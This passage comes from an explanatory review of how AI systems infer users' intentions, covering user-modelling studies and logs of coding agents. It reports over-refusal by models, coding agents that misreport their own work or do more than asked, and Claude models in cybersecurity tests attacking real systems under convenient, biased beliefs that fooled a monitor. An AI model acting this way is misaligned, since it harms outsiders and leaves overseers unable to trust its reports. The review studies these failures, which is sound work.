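Some wrongful refusals come from separate filters that screen the request before the model answers or the reply afterwards, rather than from a wrong guess about the user. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions: one with a harmless human protein, one with a protein from a serious pathogen, and one with a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% on identical requests. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models fell under the same reason code, which suggests a few standard replies rather than a judgement about each user.

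The overall refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a model separates harmless tasks from risky ones. Grok 4.20 separated them best, with a gap of about 79 percentage points between its refusal rates for the controlled and harmless versions, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 65% smaller than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the risky tasks. The gap most likely shrank because the model refused more of the harmless ones.

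A model can also understand the user's motive and still refuse. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), users wanted help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Even when helping required no dangerous knowledge, models helped in only 40.4% of cases. They helped in 7.1% of cases where the rule had none of these defects, so they took some account of whether the rule was defective. When they wrongly refused, they had probably misjudged whether the rule deserved respect rather than what the user wanted.

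*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's estimate of a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

### How charity and suspicion can coexist

Explaining a stranger's behaviour and deciding whether to help someone are different tasks. Suppose a model thinks there is a 2% chance that a request is malicious. Asked for the most likely motive, it would name a harmless one. But refusing would make sense if helping an attacker did more than 49 times as much damage as turning away an honest user, since 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. A model could therefore think nearly every user is probably honest and still refuse many of them. The idea that models weigh requests in anything like this way is a conjecture.

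Cues may also explain part of the contrast. The original whistleblowing story gives no reason for malice, and Gemma hardly ever suggested it until the story included a grudge. Words such as "exploit" may have the same effect in a request. Models may be charitable by default but react strongly to anything that looks hostile. This explanation fits both sets of results, but they come from different models and very different tasks.

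Another conjecture is that training teaches assistants to speak well of people and, separately, to refuse requests that resemble attacks. Wu and Shi's results are weak evidence against the first part. The version of Gemma without assistant training showed no stronger internal signal of a wish to harm than the trained version, so assistant training probably didn't remove one. The evidence is weak because the untrained version's ratings fell in too narrow a range for a proper comparison and few of its probe readings passed the checks.

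None of this shows whether an assistant would be charitable to the employee who copied client files, as with the whistleblower, or treat the private drive as a sign of theft. A useful experiment would be to describe the same act to the same model twice, once as something a third person did and once as something the user wants help with, and ask for the probability of each motive both times. If the model refused the user but gave the same probability of malice both times, the consequences of a mistake would better explain the refusal. If it gave a higher probability for the user, it would be more suspicious of its users than of other people.

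## Field studies in which users judge the explanation

Researchers have built several systems that watch people at their computers and infer what they are trying to do. Users can object when the system has misread them, whereas nobody can ask the fictional Dr Bauer why he reported his colleague. These field studies come closer to everyday use than the experiments described so far, but in most of them only the person being described judges the explanation.

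### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 to infer office software users' needs from their actions. The researchers first tested how well human experts could do this (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, *The Lumière Project*, 1998). Volunteers worked on tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was following their work. The experts were not told what the tasks were.

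The experts could work out the volunteers' goals, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes a goal became clear only after some confusion. Volunteers took the advice seriously even when it was wrong. They often tried the feature it mentioned, which made the expert think the guess about their goal had been right and give more advice of the same kind. The expert was treating an effect of the advice as evidence about the user, a mistake that Goldman and colleagues designed their plan-recognition model to avoid. With practice, the experts gave less advice, broke it into small steps and added conditions such as "if you are trying to do x".

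The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which things influence which, with probabilities attached. In one part of it, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user wants help. A user who wants help is more likely, for example, to pause or search through several menus. The program observes this behaviour and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that the user wants help.

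A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that at any moment 10% of users want help and, independently, 20% are distracted by something else. Users who want help, are distracted, or both have a 50% chance of pausing, and all other users have a 5% chance. Users who want help have a 60% chance of searching the menus, and those who don't have a 10% chance.

| What the program knows | Probability that the user wants help |
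|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The user has paused | 28% |
| The user has paused after searching several menus | 70% |
| The user has paused because the phone rang | 10% |

The phone call fully explains the pause, so the pause is no longer evidence that the user needs help. But Lumière received only mouse and keyboard actions and information about the open file, so it couldn't detect the call.

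Older evidence also counted for less. For some actions, experts set a half-life, measured in the number of actions the user had taken since. The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and could combine recent actions with the words of a typed question. It offered help without being asked when the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, which the user could adjust. If the user ignored the offer, it disappeared with a short apology.

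In January 1997, Microsoft released a descendant of this prototype as the Office Assistant, an animated character best known as the paper clip Clippy. It covered far more goals than the prototype but used much less evidence about each user.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals per program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
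| The user's skill | A profile kept between sessions | Not considered |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed separately |
| Help nobody asked for | When the inferred probability was high enough | When simple rules called for it |

### Was Clippy's failure one of inference?

The Assistant became notorious for the message it showed when someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Enter. The message said that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered help.

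Two people involved disagree about what went wrong. In *Lumiere Project*, a page on his website, Horvitz writes that the Bayesian component ran only when users asked for help. Fairly simple rules made the character appear with tips, which his team had worried would distract people. Steven Sinofsky, a manager on the Office team, blames the technology more. In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, he writes that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands for it to choose well. He was hurt when a Microsoft researcher later told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of the research.

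Both men have a reputation to protect, but the 1998 paper supports Horvitz's account of what Microsoft shipped. The paper, written while the researchers were still working closely with the Office team, records that Office 97 left out the part that decided when to offer help, so the Assistant wasn't a fair test of Lumière.

The letter offer relied on two inferences, that the user was writing a letter and that they needed help. The first was usually right, since somebody who types "Dear Anna" is very probably writing a letter. The second was wrong. Horvitz and colleagues had distinguished needs from goals from the start, defining a need as information or an automated action that would make a goal easier to reach. Whether someone needs help with a letter depends on their skill, and Office had dropped the skill profile.

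The Assistant also failed for reasons that had little to do with inference. Sinofsky calls the letter offer the main mistake and admits that accepting it opened an incredibly complicated tool with options that mostly went unused. The character also delivered routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file, so people saw it constantly. Neither account gives figures for how often the Assistant guessed correctly, so we can't say how much it would have helped to improve the inference.

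Sinofsky also recalls that people in early tests often praised the Assistant. Their reactions in a short session didn't predict how users would feel after months of interruptions, which is a reason to be cautious about the short studies that follow.

### Confidence in a guess about someone

Lumière's designers had to list the needs it could recognise, whereas a language model can write any sentence about a user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes GUM, a system that reads emails or screenshots and writes such sentences, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. If a user opens a wedding invitation, GUM would give a high score to the statement that they are invited to a wedding and a lower score to the statement that they need to rent a suit.

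When a new statement resembles an old one, the model revises them together. In the paper's example, GUM has recorded, with a confidence of 6, that a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then records, with the same confidence, that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combines these into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. This looks like premature commitment, though Shaikh and colleagues present it as a successful revision. The new statement is a stronger claim than either of the old ones, and the colleague may simply have asked for a recipe.

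In the first of two studies, 18 people let GUM read their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including every statement with a confidence of 10. In the second, five people let GUM watch their screens for five days and marked 79% of the sampled statements as correct. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did.

Shaikh and colleagues evaluated GUM's confidence scores with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the truth (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. GUM scored 0.17 in the email study and 0.28 in the screen study, and the researchers describe both results as calibrated.

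The scores are less impressive than that suggests. A system that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than GUM did in the screen study. One that always gave the overall share of correct statements would score 0.18 in the email study, almost as good as GUM, although this requires knowing that share in advance. GUM's main fault was giving low confidence to true statements. This is safer than giving high confidence to false ones, and the email results suggest that its highest confidence levels were informative. But an assistant that acted only on high-confidence statements would ignore much of what GUM had correctly inferred.

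The accuracy figures also combine very different kinds of statement. P4 accepted both "P4 is an employee" of a certain company, a fact anyone could read off the screen, and "P4 is unhappy with their job", an explanation of P4's behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues don't report accuracy for each kind, so the 79% is weak evidence of how well GUM infers motives.

Some of GUM's mistakes came from confusing other people's behaviour with the user's. Much of an inbox shows what other people want from its owner. When one participant received a phishing email, a message written to trick people, GUM treated its contents as the participant's own interest with fairly high confidence.

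### Explanations that feel deep

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring a person's motives from a list of observations from their screen. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups each day's observations and suggests a motive behind each group, then does the same with the results from several days. One observation can support several motives. The researchers built this method into Dawn, an assistant that uses the inferred motives to suggest useful actions.

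Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated 174 statements, half from the new method and half from GUM, on a scale from −3 to 3. For depth, they judged whether each statement revealed something important about who they were, not just what they did.

| Average rating | Zhao and colleagues' method | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

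Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth did not reduce accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That doesn't follow, since a real loss of this size could easily fail to reach significance in a study of nine people. They had expected some loss, because a statement about motive goes further beyond the evidence than a statement of fact.

One participant, P2, agreed with the inference that they were constantly preparing to put off intellectually difficult work. Another, P3, rejected the inference that she turned to social media and personal appointments when she felt pressure at work. Both inferences explain behaviour as avoidance, and both sound plausible to an outsider. But people also book appointments during the day because they need them. The model's instructions to look for conflicting or recurring behaviour may encourage such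 explanations.

A second group of 12 people used Dawn itself and found other errors. Dawn observed P14 during spring break, and its description matched her behaviour that week but not how she saw herself. It described P10's cooking with friends as in tension with his research. He agreed that the tension existed but didn't consider it a problem, although the description made him wonder whether he cooked too much. P21 found some explanations "dramatized", but also compared reading them to looking in a mirror and finally understanding.

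Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the inferred motives led to better help. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave Dawn's proposed actions 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings are modest evidence that the motives were useful, but a good suggestion can follow from a wrong motive. For example, Dawn inferred that a user writing a report switched to social media to cope with difficult work, so it proposed splitting the work into small tasks with breaks, but that advice would suit many people writing a report.

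### Goals that users can rewrite

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that gives users more control. Users first answer 12 questions about their roles, routines, worries and priorities. Tempo then monitors the screen and groups what happens there into actions, activities and finally long-term goals. Users can rewrite, merge or delete goals, and move activities from one goal to another.

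Tempo misinterpreted Sapkota's Slack messages about paperwork and a research paper as an effort to become more visible in his field. Sapkota opened this goal, saw which activity supported it and removed that activity. Tempo then moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of his goals into one.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. Before editing anything, they rated the accuracy of the goals it inferred for them at an average of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3, with 80% of the goals rated 1 or higher. They also rated goals from two simpler versions, without knowing which version had produced which goals. One lacked their answers to the 12 questions, and the other also skipped the intermediate levels and inferred goals directly from the observations. For each simpler version, participants rated 79% of the goals 1 or higher. The three versions may have been equally accurate, but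 people may also accept most plausible statements about their goals, however they were produced.

The 12 answers did raise the rating for how well the goals matched people's priorities, from 1.16 to 1.46. Some of this improvement may come from people recognising what they had just told the system. The answers could also mislead the system. P1 had to point out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

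Tempo's designers argue that users need to take part because "more data or better models cannot always resolve" which goal is right. They imagine someone who studies the cost of living in another city and texts a partner about its schools. This person may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong.

The claim is true as worded. If both goals make every observation equally probable, then by Bayes' rule their relative odds never change, however much the system observes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about wants and biases gives a more general reason. But two real goals seldom fit the evidence equally well, and the messages about schools already favour the first goal. Suppose ten independent observations are each only 1.2 times as probable under the first goal as under the second. Together they would raise the first goal's probability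 from 50% to 86%. A better model might detect such slight differences when a weaker one would miss them.

The Tempo study doesn't show how often the ambiguity remains, because all three versions used the same week of data and the researchers didn't compare stronger and weaker models. One participant, P10, said that the system would have to know about their life before the laptop, but more data could fix that gap. The better argument for involving users is that asking them can settle in seconds what might take months to observe, and that people should have a say in how a system that acts for them describes them.

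Editing also carries a risk, because Tempo treats each correction as fixed and keeps later inferences consistent with it until the user changes it. This preserves good corrections, but also goals that users only wish they had. The designers suggest asking people to review old goals from time to time.

Some users couldn't supply a correction. P2 could tell that a goal was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted a few alternatives to choose from. The volunteers in the rubber-band experiment had the same difficulty when the goal was somebody else's.

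### Can people judge their own motives?

Sun and colleagues invented their users, so they could check claims about those users against full profiles. Studies of real people usually treat the person's own judgment as the truth. There is good reason to trust that judgment on some matters, such as whether the person is changing careers, but it is less reliable on why the person does things.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, summarises the classic evidence. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences that didn't exist. In a later experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps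 at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained in detail a choice they had not made.

Wu repeated this with text written by AI. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice, but four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not notice 91% of the swaps. One person chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

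These people had little reason to care about the texts, and many would surely notice if an assistant got their job or their children wrong. A mistake about their motives would be easier to notice than one about the texts, but harder than one about their job or children. The experiments show that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, so an assistant's explanation could match the user's and still be wrong.

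People tend to accept vague descriptions as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) studied Chinese social media users who had their fortunes told by AI. Many of those who gave a clear opinion called the results accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to people looking for matches with their own lives. It also notes that sceptics rarely join such discussions and that people are more likely to post striking successes. Although the study wasn't a controlled test, it shows that a reading with no basis can feel accurate.

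Something similar may have affected the field studies. One participant recommended GUM as a replacement for zodiac signs and personality types. Sapkota and colleagues report that several people accepted Tempo's goals without checking the evidence because the goals felt validating. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, since P2 in Zhao's study agreed when told that they put off difficult work. But that statement, though unflattering, would also fit almost anyone.

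In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) asked 20 employees to rate their own way of communicating on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", before they saw a language model's ratings of them on the same statements. The model based its ratings on 90 days of their work meetings and chats. Its ratings matched theirs exactly only 24% of the time, and the average difference was 1.39 points on a five-point scale. This doesn't contradict the 80% for Tempo, because an exact match is a much stricter test than agreeing that a statement sounds right. But it suggests that people agree more easily when they see a finished description first.

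The employees then saw the model's ratings and the conversations behind them. The researchers recorded 411 reviews of particular traits.

| What the employee decided | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The two ratings agreed | 141 |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the model's | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Adopted the model's rating | 31 |
| Reached no clear decision | 55 |

When employees disagreed with the model and reached a decision, they kept their own view about two-thirds of the time. People who have already committed to an answer are willing to reject an AI's description, though some of these employees may have been defending an answer they had just given.

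The 73 reviews where employees moved their ratings towards the model's are harder to interpret. Some employees had good reason to, such as one who saw the examples and realised how much they talked. Others decided they had been too hard on themselves. The model tended to overrate desirable traits, and on average rated people's precision 1.69 points higher than they did. An employee who moved towards the model could therefore have been learning from the evidence or accepting a flattering rating. No record shows why someone put off a task as directly as a transcript shows how much they talk.

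Being watched can also change the behaviour that needs explaining. In the Tempo study, P2 worked harder than usual, P4 resisted distractions and P11 blocked WhatsApp. A system that observed them would describe the people they wanted to be, and they might then confirm the description because they wanted it to be true. A few participants became less aware of being watched during the week.

None of the studies of GUM, Dawn or Tempo checked the ratings by mixing in statements written about another participant. If people rated those statements almost as accurate as the ones about themselves, the high ratings would mean little. If they rejected those statements, the system must have picked up something specific to them, although its account of their motives could still be wrong.

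Researchers can check an AI system's reading of a user against what the user does later, without relying on the user's self-knowledge. *ProAgentBench*, by Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), contains more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. An AI system sees what someone was doing before they turned to an AI assistant and predicts what they will ask for. Tang and colleagues then compare the prediction with the actual request. But the request shows only the immediate goal. A student who asks for a summary of an article may be curious about it or behind with the reading.

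Researchers could extend this method to motives by choosing situations in which rival explanations lead to different predictions. If P2 prepares in order to avoid difficult work, P2 should prepare more when a hard task is due and less when the task is easy. If P2 just likes to be organised, the difficulty should matter much less. A system that recorded its prediction beforehand, and didn't show it to P2, could find out which explanation fits better without asking P2 to choose.

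## Records of deployed agents

Records of people using AI assistants at work can show which wrong guesses cause trouble in ordinary use, because people object to a guess when it gets in their way. The volunteers who tried GUM, Dawn and Tempo, by contrast, judged explanations because researchers asked them to. Programmers leave the fullest public records of such work. Many use coding agents, which are AI assistants that edit files and run commands, and some publish their conversations with the agent alongside their code.

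### Misread requests in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that a tool called SpecStory had saved in public projects between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions logged with the developers' consent.

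GPT-5.4 read each session for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It had to support each finding with quotations. In a second pass, the same model discarded findings that the quotations didn't support, which cut the number from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining findings and judged 93% to be genuine.

The discarded findings are a small example of over-inference. In about 2,700 of them, GPT-5.4 claimed that the agent had misread the developer's intention, although the developer had not complained. Some of these may have been real misreadings that the developer let pass, but there is no way to tell from the log.

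The table shows what went wrong in the episodes that remained. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the software | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
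| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

Agents misread intent more often than they executed a task badly, since faulty code and failed commands together account for at most 20.7% of episodes. Agents broke instructions even more often, but most of those instructions were clear, so the problem was different from guessing intent wrongly.

Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of the misreadings to requests that left out something important, where the agent filled the gap with a plausible but wrong choice. In 41% of the wrong software diagnoses, the agent likewise settled on a cause before it had looked at enough of the project. Both percentages are rough, because the model that assigned the causes matched the experts in only 72% of the cases they checked.

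In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. These figures cover all types of episode, and they don't measure how long the corrections took. Only 9.3% of episodes have a resolution in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The gap is this large mostly because the study counted only problems that a developer had objected to.

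### A question about a slide

One developer preparing a presentation asked the agent, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent changed the slides to a 4:3 format, which it described as portrait. The developer answered, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape".

The developer could have had at least three aims in asking the question: to make slide 2 match a portrait presentation, to make the other slides match slide 2, or only to learn the cause. The agent acted as if slide 2 was the problem, perhaps because people often ask why something is happening when they want it to stop. That was a reasonable first guess, but the question's wording hardly favours it over the other two.

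Van Beek and Cohen pointed out that in plan recognition one reply can sometimes serve every plausible aim. An explanation would have done so here, so the agent didn't have to choose between aims. It did offer one, saying that the presentation's theme had detected the 16:9 format and switched to landscape backgrounds, but only after it had changed the file. The change wouldn't have helped someone who wanted portrait slides either, because a 4:3 slide is still wider than it is tall.

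Another developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent said this was unnecessary because the page already had infinite scrolling. This second question was good evidence that the developer had wanted separate pages, but the agent treated it as a request for instructions and kept its first interpretation, much as models did in the controlled tests of revision.

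### Why most sessions still count as successes

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe the collection that supplied some of Tang's data. They first released it in April 2026, and by September it contained almost 18,000 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. Yet in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts.

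Both figures can be right, because a developer may correct an agent several times and still end up with working code. A session also doesn't have to go well to be rated 50. Under the judge's instructions, a session rated 50 to 69 has at least one important part unfinished or a known defect, and the developer may have had to repeat the same correction. The judge's ratings don't seem unusually high, since when two people rated 100 sessions, 88 had an average rating of 50 or more.

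The 46% overstates how often agents make mistakes, because Baumann and colleagues count a developer's change of mind as pushback even if the agent understood the original request. Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence of a breakdown and found only about 0.05 episodes per developer message in command-line sessions, the kind that make up most of SWE-chat. The samples differ, but much of this ninefold gap probably comes from the definitions.

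Claude Code asked a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. We can't tell from this figure whether it asked too rarely, because many requests are clear. But one short question would have avoided the wrong change in response to both the slide question and the pagination request.

SWE-chat also leaves out some of the worst sessions. If a developer throws away everything the agent produced, the logging tool never publishes the session. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a rating of zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. On the same assumption, the share rated 50 or more would fall from 87.5% to 70%.

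### Errors that nobody mentions

Tang's study has a similar gap within each session. If a developer quietly repairs the file or never notices the mistake, the researchers have no objection to find. Misreadings may be especially easy to miss, because a good answer to the wrong question can look correct. The study also excluded developers' preferences and values because chat logs don't reveal them reliably. The 27% therefore concerns what developers wanted done and provides very little information about why they wanted it.

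In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the errors that users don't mention, using 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Three language models tagged signs of trouble in each conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 used a summary of the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed. It judged that 63% of the conversations had failed, and in 79% of those the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. In one common kind of failure, the "silent mismatch", the AI serves a goal the user didn't have and neither mentions it.

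The 79% isn't the share of failures that users overlooked, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no chance to complain within the conversation. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

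A deeper problem with counting silent mismatches is that the judge has to infer what the user wanted without any objection to go on, which is the same kind of inference the assistant got wrong. Potts and Sudhof will therefore count some mismatches that never happened. Tang and colleagues discarded claims that rested on this kind of inference, so they will miss some real mismatches.

Errors are also harder to find in the logs of less skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the people least skilled at using AI, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. Skilled users question the answers and ask for changes, so more of their problems show up in the record. A company that relied on complaints to find wrong guesses would learn mainly about its most skilled users and might think everyone else was satisfied.

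### When the wrong explanation suits the task

The agent that changed the slides had no obvious reason to prefer its interpretation. In a set of incidents from 2026, however, the wrong explanation was the one that let the models continue.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a Claude model's task was to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional organisation. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet available, and the models acted on real organisations' systems. The models had to work out what they were looking at, which included explaining other people's behaviour, such as what the test's organisers had intended and who was responding at the other end.

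Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. It compared their answers with what the original copy had written during the run. It did the same for an internal research model, using only the period when that model was trying to decide whether the internet was real.

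| How the model described the evidence | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies: real | 79% | 66% |
| During the run: real | 1% | 31% |
| During the run: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| During the run: ambiguous | not reported | 24% |
| During the run: took no position | 27% | 7% |

The assessment therefore supports the contrast between 79% and 1%, but the two figures measure different things. The separate copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original copy had to raise the matter unprompted. Anthropic describes the 1%, which represents three cases, as a share of all actions, but the run had almost 1,900 actions, so the percentage must refer to a smaller set. Neither point eliminates the difference between the figures. Even if we leave out the evidence on which Mythos 5 took no position, it described less than 2% of the rest as real.

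The separate copies also lacked information that an honest reasoner would use: the original copy had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. This justifies a strong prior. Suppose the original copy began 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each clue was twice as probable on a real system as in a simulation. After one clue it should still be 98% sure, so it could reasonably call that clue part of the simulation. But after ten independent clues, it should be only 9% sure.

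Designers of these tests try to make them realistic, so each clue may be weaker than that. A simulation that can imitate one website can also probably imitate others. For both reasons, an honest reasoner might have taken much longer to change its mind. The comparison shows that context strongly affected how Mythos 5 read the evidence, but it can't show whether the model was mistaken in good faith.

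### Telling an honest mistake from a convenient one

A model that has made an honest mistake in explaining something should become less confident as evidence against its explanation builds up, and should change its actions accordingly. A model that holds a wrong explanation because it is convenient keeps it for the actions it permits. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. Its researchers tested for it by stopping the recorded run at chosen points, changing something or asking a question, and letting the model continue.

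Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence that the systems were real continued to grow. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, giving it clearer signs that its target was a real system raised the share of replies mentioning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. If it had gone ahead because it believed the target was simulated, this much doubt should have stopped it more often.

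When the model admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, calling the original figure "a lazy hedge". The researchers had given it no new evidence, but their question had made the 5% awkward to defend.

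Other results count against the idea that Mythos 5 simply didn't care. When a message stated that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated alternative. It may also have kept going partly because it was already under way. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns.

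Momentum alone could bias how a reasoner interprets evidence, because a reasoner anchored on a conclusion will fit new evidence to it whether or not the conclusion is convenient. Researchers can separate this effect from the pull of a convenient answer by changing the incentive while keeping the evidence the same. Anthropic came close to doing this with the research model, which had lost access to its intended target when the target machine was shut down as part of the test. When new instructions allowed the model to give up without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing the target. This suggests that pressure to finish contributed to what followed in the original test, although the experiment measured whether the model stopped, not how it interpreted the evidence.

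Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and in 89% of answers it said that the company was real. But it took the shared name, and the fact that it could reach the company's website, as signs that the company was part of the exercise. Asked to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave these averages:

| Explanation | Average probability |
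|---|---|
| A real company that had an arrangement with the organisers | 47% |
| A system built for the exercise | 27% |
| A real company with no connection to the exercise | 25% |

The model estimated that its best explanation was more likely false than true, and that there was a 25% chance it was harming an outsider. When asked, it included the true explanation among the candidates, but it almost never raised it unprompted. When researchers replayed important moments, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs.

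Opus 4.7's actions did depend on its explanation, which makes its mistake look more honest than Mythos 5's. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect, since the model already accepted this. A notice denying access reduced the share of trials in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was still careless, because whenever it was asked who had given it permission, it conceded that nobody had.

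Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In simulated versions of the test, the model often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

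The tests were unusual because they told models to attack something, ran without the usual safeguards and sometimes had no solution within their limits. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In its simulated tests, its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, showed less biased reasoning than Mythos 5. But milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined for recent models, such as when a model decided that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. An assistant doing office work could reason the same way about a person, for example by deciding that a user who hasn't answered a question must have agreed.

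### The investigators' first explanation

Anthropic's researchers also had to explain their models' behaviour, and their first explanation didn't hold up. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) said that the models had acted under a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as their developers intend.

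By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The July account had treated the models' written reasoning as a reliable report of why they acted. Anthropic's later experiments tested that assumption by changing the evidence and observing what the models did.

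The July report already contained some evidence against the first explanation. It recorded that Mythos 5 had recognised early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but had then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A reader could have suspected from this that the model's belief was convenient. The July explanation was also convenient for Anthropic, since a configuration error is less damaging to an AI company than a badly behaved model. That doesn't show that Anthropic chose the explanation for this reason, and haste is enough to explain the choice. But the company's interest in the answer is a good reason to want outside investigators, and Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the records.

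The revised account also has limits. Anthropic found signs of unspoken doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity, but it calls the results inconclusive because its tools can produce made-up explanations. It says it still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them.

An automated monitor was misled in the same way as the July investigators. Anthropic tested whether a system that reviews its models' activity would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it accepted the claim that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

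## Trials of remedies

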